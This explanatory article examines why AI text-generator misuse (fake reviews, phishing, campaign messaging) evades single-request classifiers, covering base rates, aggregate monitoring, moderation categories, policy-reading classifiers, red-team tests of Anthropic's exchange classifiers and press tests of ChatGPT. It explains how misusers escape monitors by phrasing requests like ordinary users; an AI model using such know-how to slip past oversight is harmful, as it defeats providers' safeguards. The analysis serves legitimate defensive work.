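# Detecting misuse of text generators when each request looks harmless

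## Why a harmless-looking request can be part of misuse

Text generators are AI models that write prose on request. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to them, and each company publishes a usage policy that forbids spam, fraud and covert propaganda, among many other uses. The companies enforce these policies partly with automated detectors. Misuse is easiest to detect when the request or the reply contains something objectionable in itself, such as a threat. But much forbidden use consists of requests for short pieces of ordinary writing, and many other customers ask for the same thing with no bad purpose.

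A diner and a seller of fake reviews might both ask a text generator for a favourable restaurant review of about 80 words that mentions the grilled fish and the friendly staff. The diner ate there last night, liked the place and wants help because she writes slowly. The seller is working for the restaurant and has never visited it. The model returns much the same paragraph to both. The diner has done nothing wrong, but the seller's use breaks Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which lists fake reviews next to astroturfing (the staging of popular support that does not exist). The US Federal Trade Commission once brought a case against a review-writing tool, Rytr.

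A detector that reads only the text must treat the seller and the diner alike, because it gives the same text the same score. At any threshold, it flags both or neither. A larger model or a human expert would face the same limit, because the input doesn't show whether the sender ate the fish, which is the fact that separates the two cases. In practice, two requests rarely match word for word, and a seller may phrase things a little differently from a diner, but those differences are usually weak evidence.

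The finished review reveals little more than the request does. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones. They were right 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Language models did no better. People were too suspicious of positive reviews, while the models tended to accept reviews as real. Even a perfect test for machine-written text would not help the company that runs the text generator, since its own model wrote both paragraphs. Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy purchase verification, which checks the reviewer rather than the text.

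Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that harmless-looking requests in general can be part of misuse. Their main example is phishing, where an email lures its reader to a malicious page or attachment. The email's text is an ordinary message about a deadline or a document, and the model that drafts it never receives the malicious page or attachment. They argue that the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails.

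Asking customers about their purpose doesn't reliably reveal misuse either. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, says that Claude typically cannot verify what people say about themselves or their intentions. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the reply that works best across all of them, in effect setting a policy for everyone who might plausibly send it. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would do harm. Others are fine even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small. A restaurant review presumably falls in the second group, so Claude writes it for the seller as well as the diner. The constitution accepts such mistakes because Claude is not the only safeguard.

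### What a detector can read

Business customers usually reach a model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the model and receive text. OpenAI's services agreement lets customers build the API into their own applications and offer those to end users. One account may therefore belong to a single person or to a company with many thousands of users.

A single-request classifier is a program that scores one request, its reply, or both for policy violations, without using any other history. OpenAI's moderation endpoint for developers is one example. It takes a text and returns a yes-or-no flag, along with a score between 0 and 1 for each of its harm categories. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

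An aggregate monitor combines evidence from many requests, conversations or accounts. Research papers often call such a monitor "stateful". *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), for example, uses the term for a monitor that reasons over many independent user inputs. Several groups have tested aggregate monitors, but they remain the less common design. According to *Magnet* (2026), many commonly used misuse detectors largely assume that the harmful request will be visible within one conversation. Providers can look across conversations, and Anthropic says it has "visibility into patterns across many interactions" that individual conversations may not reveal.

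### Where the harm lies if not in the wording

A request looks harmless when many legitimate users make the same one, so its wording does not reveal misuse. The harm can come from a topic that the policy restricts, from how the text is later used, or from many outputs combined. These sources of harm differ in how much a detector could find.

Restricted topics are the easiest case. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid political campaigning and lobbying. Suppose a volunteer asks for a courteous letter urging the neighbours to vote for a school board candidate. The letter contains nothing false or hostile, so a classifier that looks for hatred or violence will not flag it. It counts as misuse only because the provider forbids it, and providers' rules differ. An earlier Anthropic policy also banned promoting a candidate or party. The current one drops that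 ban and targets political deception, such as made-up endorsements or automated messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. So the letter breaks OpenAI's rules but not Anthropic's. A classifier built for OpenAI's rule could use the mention of a candidate as a signal, but it would be hard to separate a campaign letter from, say, a civics exercise.

Later use is harder to judge, because the act that makes it misuse may not have happened yet when the model replies. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of homework, where the model has no information on whether the essay it is writing is for coursework. A student may hand in the essay as her own, which OpenAI's policy forbids as academic dishonesty, while a teacher may want the same essay as a sample answer. Similarly, the restaurant review becomes a fake review when someone posts it under a false pretence, on a website the provider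 does not run.

Aggregate harm comes from many outputs together, not from any one of them. A government office exists to answer polite enquiries, but forty thousand automated ones would keep its staff from helping anyone else. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our usage policy*, which sets rules for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence), lists spamming government services and manipulating online polls under "scaled abuse". Because each message in such a campaign may be unobjectionable, the messages should be judged together.

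Real misuse often combines these. When someone sells fake reviews, the harm comes when the reviews are used later, but the seller also needs a great many of them to make a living, and that volume leaves a trace that the individual requests do not.

### Why rare misuse swamps a good classifier

So far the problem has been missing evidence. A second problem remains even when a classifier is quite accurate, and it comes from the rarity of misuse. Four terms are needed to describe it:

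- The base rate is the share of all requests, conversations or accounts that belong to misuse.
- Recall is the share of misuse that a detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of legitimate use that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are misuse.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are part of misuse, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a single-request classifier has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which would be optimistic for requests that look harmless.

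| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate use | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| All requests | 100,890 | 9,899,110 | 10,000,000 |

The classifier flags 900 requests correctly and about 100,000 wrongly, so its precision is about 0.9%. At one minute per flag, human reviewers would need nearly 1,700 hours to find those 900 requests. If the provider instead blocked every flagged request, it would block about 111 legitimate requests for each one it blocked correctly.

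Raising recall to 100% increases precision only to about 1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% instead increases it to about 47%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this point about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the fallacy still affected that field, with no clear understanding of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

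This mistake is also common outside security. In a well-known example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test for it has a 5% false positive rate. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and one sick person will test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 1 in 51, or 2%, chance of being ill. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) studies the same error among students in an introductory machine learning course, and describes working with counts instead of percentages, as in this example, as a known remedy.

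Published test results can hide the problem, because researchers often test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. On 1,000 of each, the same classifier as in the table would flag 900 harmful cases and 10 harmless ones, for a precision of 98.9%. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety API, warns that precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare, so it also computes precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

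Measurements on real detectors also show precision falling sharply when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors of AI agents under an attacker's control. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen non-attack about 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% of cases were attacks, the calculated precision was 0.4%.

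Precision also depended heavily on the legitimate cases in the test. At the 2% base rate, it was 11.7% when all the non-attacks were plainly benign and 3.9% when all of them were "hard negatives", the harmless cases that the detector flags more often. Hijacked agents are a different problem from fake reviews, so the exact numbers do not carry over. But when misuse requests look harmless, nearly all the relevant legitimate traffic consists of hard negatives, which suggests that the lower figure is the better guide.

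### How weak evidence adds up

Bayes' rule gives the same result in a form that also shows what an aggregate monitor could gain. In terms of odds, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of misuse before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under misuse divided by its probability under legitimate use. The classifier in the table flags 90% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by 90 gives posterior odds of about 1 to 111, which matches the precision of 0.9%. When the diner and the seller are equally likely to send a given text, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

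Suppose that a misuser is 1.2 times as likely as a legitimate user to send each request on an account, and that about one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser. One request raises the odds of misuse from about 1 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000, which is too small a change to help enforcement. If the requests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Fifty requests then multiply the odds by 1.2 to the power of 50, or about 9,100, which brings them to 0.91 to 1. That is a probability of about 48%, high enough to justify human review.

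Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judging an account after hundreds of queries is much easier than judging each query separately, because analysts have much more information and can also use an attack that has already happened as evidence of intent.

Combining evidence from many requests helps only if a misuser's requests differ from legitimate ones in some way that the monitor records. If they don't, each request has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and multiplying any number of these ratios still gives 1. The difference need not be in the wording of any one request. It can be in the rate of requests, for example, since few diners review fifty restaurants in an afternoon.

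The gain also depends on knowing which requests come from the same sender. If the provider cannot tell that all fifty do, it has to judge each one separately, with a 1.2 in 10,000 probability of misuse. *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* (lemonhope, 2023) compares this to a shopper who buys duct tape, zip ties, prepaid phones and large burlap sacks. A shop assistant would notice all four in one basket. Spotting them across separate purchases takes a persistent identifier, a log, and somebody willing to connect the purchases and act on them.

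Grouping can also go wrong by combining requests from unrelated people. Suppose a restaurant-booking app sends all its users' requests through one API account. A monitor that multiplied the ratios across thousands of diners could mistake an honest company for a review mill. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers to attach safety identifiers to their requests, which give a stable way to trace activity to an individual end user. When one actor runs several accounts, the provider needs to establish that the same actor is behind them, which is called account linking.

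Real requests are not independent, so 9,100 is a high-end figure for the factor that fifty weak signals of one kind can yield. A marketing agency with honest clients may ask for fifty favourable blurbs as part of its normal work. Whatever made the first request look faintly suspicious also applies to the other forty-nine, so counting it as fifty separate signals is an error. If the fifty requests carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the factor drops from 9,100 to about 6.

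The example also makes detection look easier than it is by assuming that every request points towards misuse. Suppose, more realistically, that reviews make up 12% of a misuser's requests and 10% of everyone else's. Each review request still multiplies the odds of misuse by 1.2, but every other request now multiplies them by about 0.98. On average, fifty requests from the misuser then multiply the odds by only about 1.1, and raising the odds from 1 in 10,000 to even takes about 4,400 requests.

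*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) proves a general version of this for attempts to copy a model through its answers. Even a test that is told which accounts to watch needs a minimum average time to detect the copying, and that time grows as the traffic more closely resembles benign use. The paper also proves that if groups of legitimate accounts sometimes behave just like a coordinated group, the chance of catching the real one is at most the permitted false alarm rate divided by the probability that such a legitimate group appears. With a 1% false alarm rate and a lookalike group in one week out of ten, no test can catch more than 10% of the real cases.

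## OpenAI's moderation classifiers and the rules they do not cover

A moderation classifier checks each request on its own for a fixed list of content categories, such as threats or sexual material. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the one it offers to developers.

### How a moderation classifier is built

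To build its moderation classifiers, OpenAI first wrote definitions of five main categories (sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment), with subcategories for more and less severe cases. Under these definitions, sex education is not a violation, and neither is a hateful remark that someone quotes in order to comment on it.

People then label many texts according to the definitions. If the instructions are vague, labellers fall back on their own judgment, and their inconsistent labels are harder for the model to learn from. OpenAI therefore held regular sessions on borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

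To build the classifier, the researchers took a small GPT model already trained on a large body of text. They replaced the part that predicts the next word with eight outputs, one for each main category and each of three especially severe subcategories. They then trained the model so that its scores matched the human labels as closely as possible. Users of the classifier choose the threshold above which a category's score counts as a flag. A lower threshold raises recall but wrongly flags more legitimate text.

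OpenAI had trouble finding enough harmful examples to train its classifier. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats, or one hateful threat in nearly 6,000 prompts. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current version of the classifier helps choose what people label next. The classifier scores a large random sample of real traffic, with personal information masked. Labellers then receive some texts picked at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. OpenAI adds their labels to the training data for the next version, then repeats the process.

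Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random sampling. They started each method with 6,000 labelled texts and ran three rounds, picking about 2,000 more texts per round from a pool of 500,000. About 40% of the texts picked by active learning qualified for at least one moderation label, compared with 3.4% of those picked at random. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the active learning picks and 0.03% of the random ones, a 22-fold difference. Where real examples were still too scarce, the researchers had GPT-3 write some.

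These methods depend on labellers being able to recognise a violation from the text alone, which they can't do with a fake restaurant review. Active learning finds rare examples to label, but it doesn't help when the text doesn't show whether it breaks a rule.

The finished classifier did well on the categories it was built for. The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On OpenAI's own test set, the classifier scored 0.80 for hateful content and 0.74 for violence, while Perspective API, an existing tool for finding toxic comments, scored 0.69 and 0.52. On a set of toxic comments from Perspective's makers, Perspective scored 0.98 and OpenAI's classifier scored 0.93, although the two tools' categories match only approximately there. Markov and colleagues take this as evidence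 that a classifier's training categories need to match its intended use. If they are right, there is little reason to expect a classifier for hate and violence to detect spam.

### The GPT-3 filter and the review of applications

Before this classifier, OpenAI offered developers a simpler content filter for GPT-3, which labelled text 0 (safe), 1 (sensitive) or 2 (unsafe). The unsafe label covered profanity, hateful language and sexual material, and the sensitive label topics such as politics and religion. When Giada asked *How does the content filter work?* on OpenAI's developer forum, someone replied that it was "built to err on the side of caution".

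Code that developers shared in *Content-Filter JS code*, another forum thread, shows how they applied the labels. The filter reported its confidence as the natural logarithm of a probability. Developers accepted the unsafe label only if this number was at least −0.355, a probability of about 70%. Otherwise they used whichever of the other two labels was more likely.

It was less clear what to do with text labelled sensitive. One developer in the thread quoted the documentation, which said to accept a 0 or 1 as the filter's outcome, and asked whether that meant carrying on as normal. Some of the shared code did that and blocked only unsafe text. Others cared about the topic itself. *ProdRev* (2025), a system that works with product reviews, ran the reviews through the filter to check whether they were safe in "ethical, political, and religious" terms. The label indicated what a text was about,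 but not whether anyone was misusing the model.

OpenAI also had an approval process at the time for every application that used GPT-3 or the API, according to Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* (2021), a book for developers. A reviewer could ask what a product was for and who would use it, which no classifier can determine from a single request. The review could also rule out a whole type of product. In February 2021, according to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI clarified that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not permitted, however harmless any one post might be. In November 2021, ITPro reported that OpenAI also prohibited projects that let others knowingly generate content with political themes, in a passage quoted by the First Amendment Coalition.

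OpenAI ended the review in two steps. From October 2022, developers who followed the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. In November, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would monitor for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". Reviewing every application by hand would presumably have become very expensive as the customer base grew. But without the review, OpenAI had to infer from traffic what it could previously ask developers.

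*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which OpenAI published in March 2022, reported that the company had stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI's guidelines and detection work had focused on misleading political content and, for its coding model, on malware. The company also encountered misuse that it had not anticipated or had not expected to be so common, including spam promotions for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

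Those two examples pose different problems for a classifier. Racist role-play contains hateful language, which OpenAI's in-house classifiers looked for, along with erotic content, violence, harassment and self-harm. An advertisement for a food supplement need not contain any of these, and a legitimate seller may ask for a very similar one.

OpenAI also reported a pilot study which found that limiting the length of the model's output had little effect on policy violations. The company had set the limits because earlier influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway opinion, had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI came to think that short texts that amplify misleading content could be the greater risk. Short texts are harder for single-request classifiers to judge because they usually contain less evidence than long ones.

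### What flagging by topic costs

Most people who write about a sensitive topic mean no harm, so nearly all the text flagged by a filter for politics and religion comes from journalists, students, clergy and other legitimate users.

The classifiers also flag text about some groups more often than text about others. Zong and Krishnamachari (2022) reported in *A Survey on GPT-3* that the GPT-3 filter had a high false positive rate, and gave the example of a positive text that it flagged because of the word "lesbian". OpenAI's later classifier made similar errors. An early version classified the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, and another version could make the same mistake with "all immigrants", possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples with that phrase were hateful.

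To reduce this bias, Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples built from templates that paired the same insult with different subjects, so that calling an ethnic group selfish counted as hateful but calling a blanket selfish did not. The classifier's average score on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. The bias shrank but did not disappear, and the researchers warned that the word "gay" might still raise the hate score.

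Some errors had no obvious connection to any topic. Osho, in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, reported that the GPT-3 filter had labelled a text about the Japanese words for mouse, bird, deer and sheep as unsafe. The filter's confidence was 70.16%, just over the threshold of 70.12%.

A wrong flag wastes some time if the developer sends flagged texts to a human reviewer, but it turns customers away if the developer blocks every flagged text. The classifier can flag even a model's refusal if the refusal mentions the harmful request.

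Flagging by topic is easier to justify when few legitimate users need the topic and the possible harm is extreme. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system, introduced with GPT-5, which sorts requests by risk and currently acts on suspicious biological or chemical activity. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. Life scientists who need a less restricted version can apply to a special access programme. Applying is a burden, but it falls on a fairly small group whose members can often show who they are and where they work. Requiring everyone who wants help with a product review to apply in the same way would be unreasonable.

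### The moderation categories beside the usage policy

OpenAI's current moderation endpoint has 13 categories, compared with eight in the 2022 paper. The new ones are threatening harassment, two categories for advice on illicit acts, and two subcategories of self-harm. The table below compares the definitions in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide with the company's current usage policy. Neither document links its items to the other's, so the matches are based only on wording.

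| What the usage policy forbids | Closest endpoint category | How well they match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threats, intimidation and harassment | Harassment; harassment/threatening | Closely |
| Promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Self-harm; self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions | Closely |
| Sexualising children | Sexual/minors | Closely, but for text only |
| Terrorism and violence, including hate-based violence | Violence; hate/threatening; illicit/violent | Partly: the violence category also covers mere depictions |
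| Illicit activities, and weapons development or procurement | Illicit; illicit/violent | Partly: these cover advice and instructions |
| Non-consensual intimate content | Sexual | Partly: the category does not depend on consent |
| Defamation | None | |
| Deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation | None | Illicit would cover advice on how to commit fraud |
| Spam | None | |
| Fake grassroots support and fake reviews (not named, but presumably deceit) | None | |
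| Academic dishonesty | None | |
| Political campaigning and lobbying | None | |
| Profiling people without their authorisation | None | |
| Using outputs to train substitute models | None | |

The classifiers closely match OpenAI's rules only where the harm is visible in the words. Most of the rules they do not cover depend on a fact from outside the text, as with homework and fake reviews. Whether a statement is defamatory depends partly on whether it is true, and a message becomes spam when somebody sends it to many people who did not ask for it.

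Political campaigning is usually recognizable from the text itself, and some classifiers have a category for it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), which surveys safety filters for open models, lists an NVIDIA classifier with categories for political campaigning, fraud and deception, and plagiarism. It also lists a version of Meta's Llama Guard with a category for elections. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has a category for politically sensitive topics. It also has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, much like the middle label of the old GPT-3 filter.

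OpenAI could add categories for the rules its moderation classifiers do not cover. A fraud category might catch a message that asks for a stranger's bank password, but it would probably miss a polite reminder about an invoice that does not exist.

The classifiers can also flag content that the rules allow. In OpenAI's example of the endpoint's output, a frame from a war film gets a violence score of 0.86 and is flagged, although the usage policy does not forbid war films in general.

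The endpoint is a tool for developers, so an empty row does not prove that OpenAI cannot detect that kind of misuse. The company runs its own checks on API traffic, and its safety guide mentions safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring. OpenAI may well have undisclosed internal detectors for spam or fraud. But the free endpoint gives developers no category for most of the misuse discussed here.

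### Classifiers that read a written policy

To add a rule to a conventional moderation classifier, developers have to label new examples and retrain it. A policy-reading classifier avoids this because the developer gives it a written policy along with the text, and it judges whether the text violates the policy. OpenAI first described using GPT-4 this way, then in October 2025 released two models built for the task, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and run.

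OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and had to judge a text under all of them. The larger model got 46.3% of the texts right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model.

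These figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would score only 47% if its errors were independent. Even so, a provider with many rules should expect a fair number of mistakes.

The other tests used public data. On the test set that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper, both models had an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall) of 82.9%. On ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to a chatbot, they scored 79.3% and 79.9%. Both sets mainly cover harm that a reader can see in the text, so neither tests how well a model would enforce a rule against fake reviews or cheating.

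OpenAI says that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform a policy-reading model, and that policy-reading models are slow and expensive to run on all content. It uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner checks, and sometimes runs Safety Reasoner without delaying the reply to the user. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

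Other developers have since built similar models. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes one that accepts either a custom policy or a list of categories, and rates both the user's request and the model's reply.

Policy-reading classifiers could fill several of the empty rows in the table. A provider that bans campaign letters can define them in writing, with exceptions for civics exercises, and start using the rule without first collecting thousands of labelled letters. These classifiers help much less with a rule such as "no reviews by people who have not used the product". A classifier can interpret that rule correctly and still be unable to tell whether the reviewer used the product.

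### Classifiers that read the request with the reply

Some replies look harmless until one sees the request. An earlier Anthropic system, Constitutional Classifiers, used one classifier for the request and another that saw only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which first checks the request and then keeps checking the reply in light of the request as the model writes. It enforces a "constitution" of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

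The researchers invited people to try to break the system by getting detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little less than half the rate. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

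To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight first stage that uses the model's internal activity to select exchanges for closer inspection. They tested the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its decisions alongside normal service. The first stage passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. None found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

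The paper compares the new design's 0.05% flag rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for its first version. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers' own build of the older design flagged only 0.073% of requests. The 0.05% rate is still very low, at about one request in 2,000.

Using two stages also means that a broad first flag blocks far fewer users. The system sends roughly 110 exchanges to the second stage for every one it refuses, so a flagged user usually still gets an answer. OpenAI's biology safeguards similarly start with a fast classifier that only checks whether the content is about biology. But this design needs a second stage that can determine whether an exchange is harmful. With weapons it often can, because detailed instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them.

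An exchange classifier for fake reviews would catch some sellers. A request for forty reviews in the voices of forty different customers is suspicious in a way that no single review is, and a classifier that saw only the finished reviews one by one would miss it. But the exchange classifier would have no such evidence against a seller who asks for one review at a time, in the words an ordinary customer would use.

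## OpenAI's ban on political campaign text

OpenAI has restricted political text since at least 2021, but ChatGPT wrote messages that the rules appeared to forbid when the Washington Post tested it in 2023 and again in 2026. A ban on campaign writing should be easier to enforce than a ban on fake reviews, because text that urges people to vote for someone usually names the candidate.

### The 2023 rule

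OpenAI's early rules banned all political uses and gave fundraising emails as an example, according to *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a thread on the company's developer forum. In 2023 Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the New York Times that campaigns could use OpenAI's tools, and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". After the newspaper's enquiry, OpenAI reworded the rules to forbid "generating high volumes of campaign materials".

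The revised rule also covered material aimed at specific demographic groups, and chatbots that provide campaign information or engage in advocacy or lobbying. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that the rule made an exception for grassroots advocacy groups. The Mozilla Foundation later quoted the demographic part as "generating campaign materials personalized to or targeted at specific demographics".

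A classifier that checks one request at a time can detect that a text concerns an election, and can identify the audience if the sender names one. It can't measure volume unless the sender requests all the texts at once. It also can't distinguish a grassroots group from a party headquarters, or a message that volunteers will send to voters from one that a student wants to analyze in an essay.

In spring 2023, OpenAI also said it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to campaigns or lobbying, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*. A detector of large volumes generally has to count across requests, which makes it an aggregate monitor.

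OpenAI needed no classifier in the case behind Semafor's headline. FiscalNote, a company in Washington, got into trouble over how it had described two connected products. One of them, VoterVoice, helps well-funded interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials.

### The Washington Post's 2023 test

In August 2023, The Washington Post asked ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump and a case to convince a city dweller in their twenties to vote for Joe Biden. Engadget reported that ChatGPT answered both requests immediately. The first reply included a call to "prioritize economic growth, job creation, and a safe environment for your family". The second listed Biden administration policies that benefit young urban voters.

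Both prompts named a candidate and a demographic group, which was enough information for a classifier to recognise targeted campaign material. The test therefore shows that ChatGPT was not refusing even obvious violations about five months after OpenAI had tightened its policy. It doesn't show that the rule was unenforceable. OpenAI might have flagged such requests without blocking them, which a test of this kind cannot detect.

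Malfacini told the Post that OpenAI wanted to avoid "unintentionally blocking" legitimate content, such as disease-prevention campaign materials or small-business marketing. She conceded that the nuance in the rules would make them hard to enforce.

That explanation fits some requests better than others. A message encouraging women in their forties to book a mammogram is structured much like the Post's first prompt. A crude classifier for targeted persuasion might flag both, though one that also checks for candidates' names should be able to separate them. A health charity's text in favour of a tax on sugary drinks is harder to classify, because it is ordinary public health work that becomes campaign material once the tax is on the ballot.

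The Mozilla Foundation got a similar result in 2024, when its researchers produced personalised campaign ads in about five minutes with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI has since replaced the models and rewritten the rule, so both tests are out of date.

### How the rule changed

Before the 2024 elections, OpenAI said it would not let people build applications for political campaigning or lobbying until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion.

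In October 2025 OpenAI adopted one set of rules for all its products and shortened its campaign rule to a ban on any use for "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", where demobilization means discouraging people from voting. The new clause didn't mention volume or demographic groups, so as written it banned a whole topic. OpenAI's current policy keeps the same clause.

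OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* narrows the ban considerably. It defines political campaigning as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether the advocacy is direct or implied. OpenAI's statement for the midterms, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), describes the ban the same way. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* noted that the formal policy, by contrast, bans "any use" for campaigning. A volunteer's letter for a school board candidate would break the formal policy but might not count as campaigning under the help article's definition.

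The definition separates permitted from banned campaign work largely by how the words will reach voters. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech, a script or talking points for a person to deliver, but not to create campaign emails, text messages, robocalls, social media posts or personalised ads. It also may not use ChatGPT to produce separate messages for different groups of voters, even if a human reviews them before they go out. Nor may it run chatbots that talk to voters or use the model to decide which voter should get which message. These limits apply to all users, and the article makes no exception for grassroots groups.

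The same three sentences about childcare can therefore be permitted in a speech but forbidden in a mass email. The restriction was originally on a topic, but it now depends partly on how the text is later used, which a classifier usually can't detect from a draft. OpenAI advises campaigns to ask themselves whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts messages at scale or automates their distribution. OpenAI may not know the answer, even though the campaign does.

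API traffic can reveal more than a chat does about how the text will be used. A developer who builds a chatbot for voters normally has to describe the model's job in instructions sent with each request. If the model can send text messages, the request will usually describe that tool as well. A classifier could detect either description. It would have much less evidence if the developer requested a plain paragraph and passed it to other software.

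### Tests during the 2026 midterm campaign

The Post tested ChatGPT again in 2026, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes its article at length. In late July and early August, the newspaper asked for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and ChatGPT wrote several. When the Post repeated the prompt around the start of September, ChatGPT declined to write messages "specifically targeted at a demographic group such as moms" and offered general fundraising language instead.

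The Post also asked ChatGPT for an email soliciting donations for a particular candidate. ChatGPT sometimes wrote it, then refused the same prompt later that day.

A text generator chooses its words partly at random, so a borderline request can succeed once and fail the next time. A handful of attempts can't show how often such requests fail, or whether OpenAI had tightened its safeguards between the summer and September. But the results show that enforcement was still inconsistent three years after the first test, even when the violation was visible in the prompt. ChatGPT's offer is also odd because OpenAI's list of prohibited uses begins with campaign emails and texts, whether or not they target a group.

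The Post tested the chatbot, so its results don't show how the API responds to the same requests. They also don't show whether OpenAI acted against any campaign afterwards. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI set up a "war room" in the last week before the vote to watch for uses that violated its terms.

The Post found in campaign finance records that 39 congressional candidates and about 30 political action committees and parties had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. The largest political spender, the Republican National Committee, had paid roughly $9,700. Payment alone doesn't indicate a violation, since OpenAI allows campaigns to use its models for research, planning and paperwork, but two candidates stated in their filings that they had used the subscription for advertising. Eric Wilson, a Republican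 digital strategist, told the newspaper that most people in campaigns were using AI to write emails, ad copy and scripts, but that nobody would publicize it.

### Anthropic's rule on deception and targeting

Anthropic's 2024 policy banned promoting candidates, parties, issues or positions, and soliciting votes or donations, according to *Updating our Usage Policy*. The company dropped this approach in September 2025. *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users had found that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. The replacement prohibits uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or involve "voter and campaign targeting".

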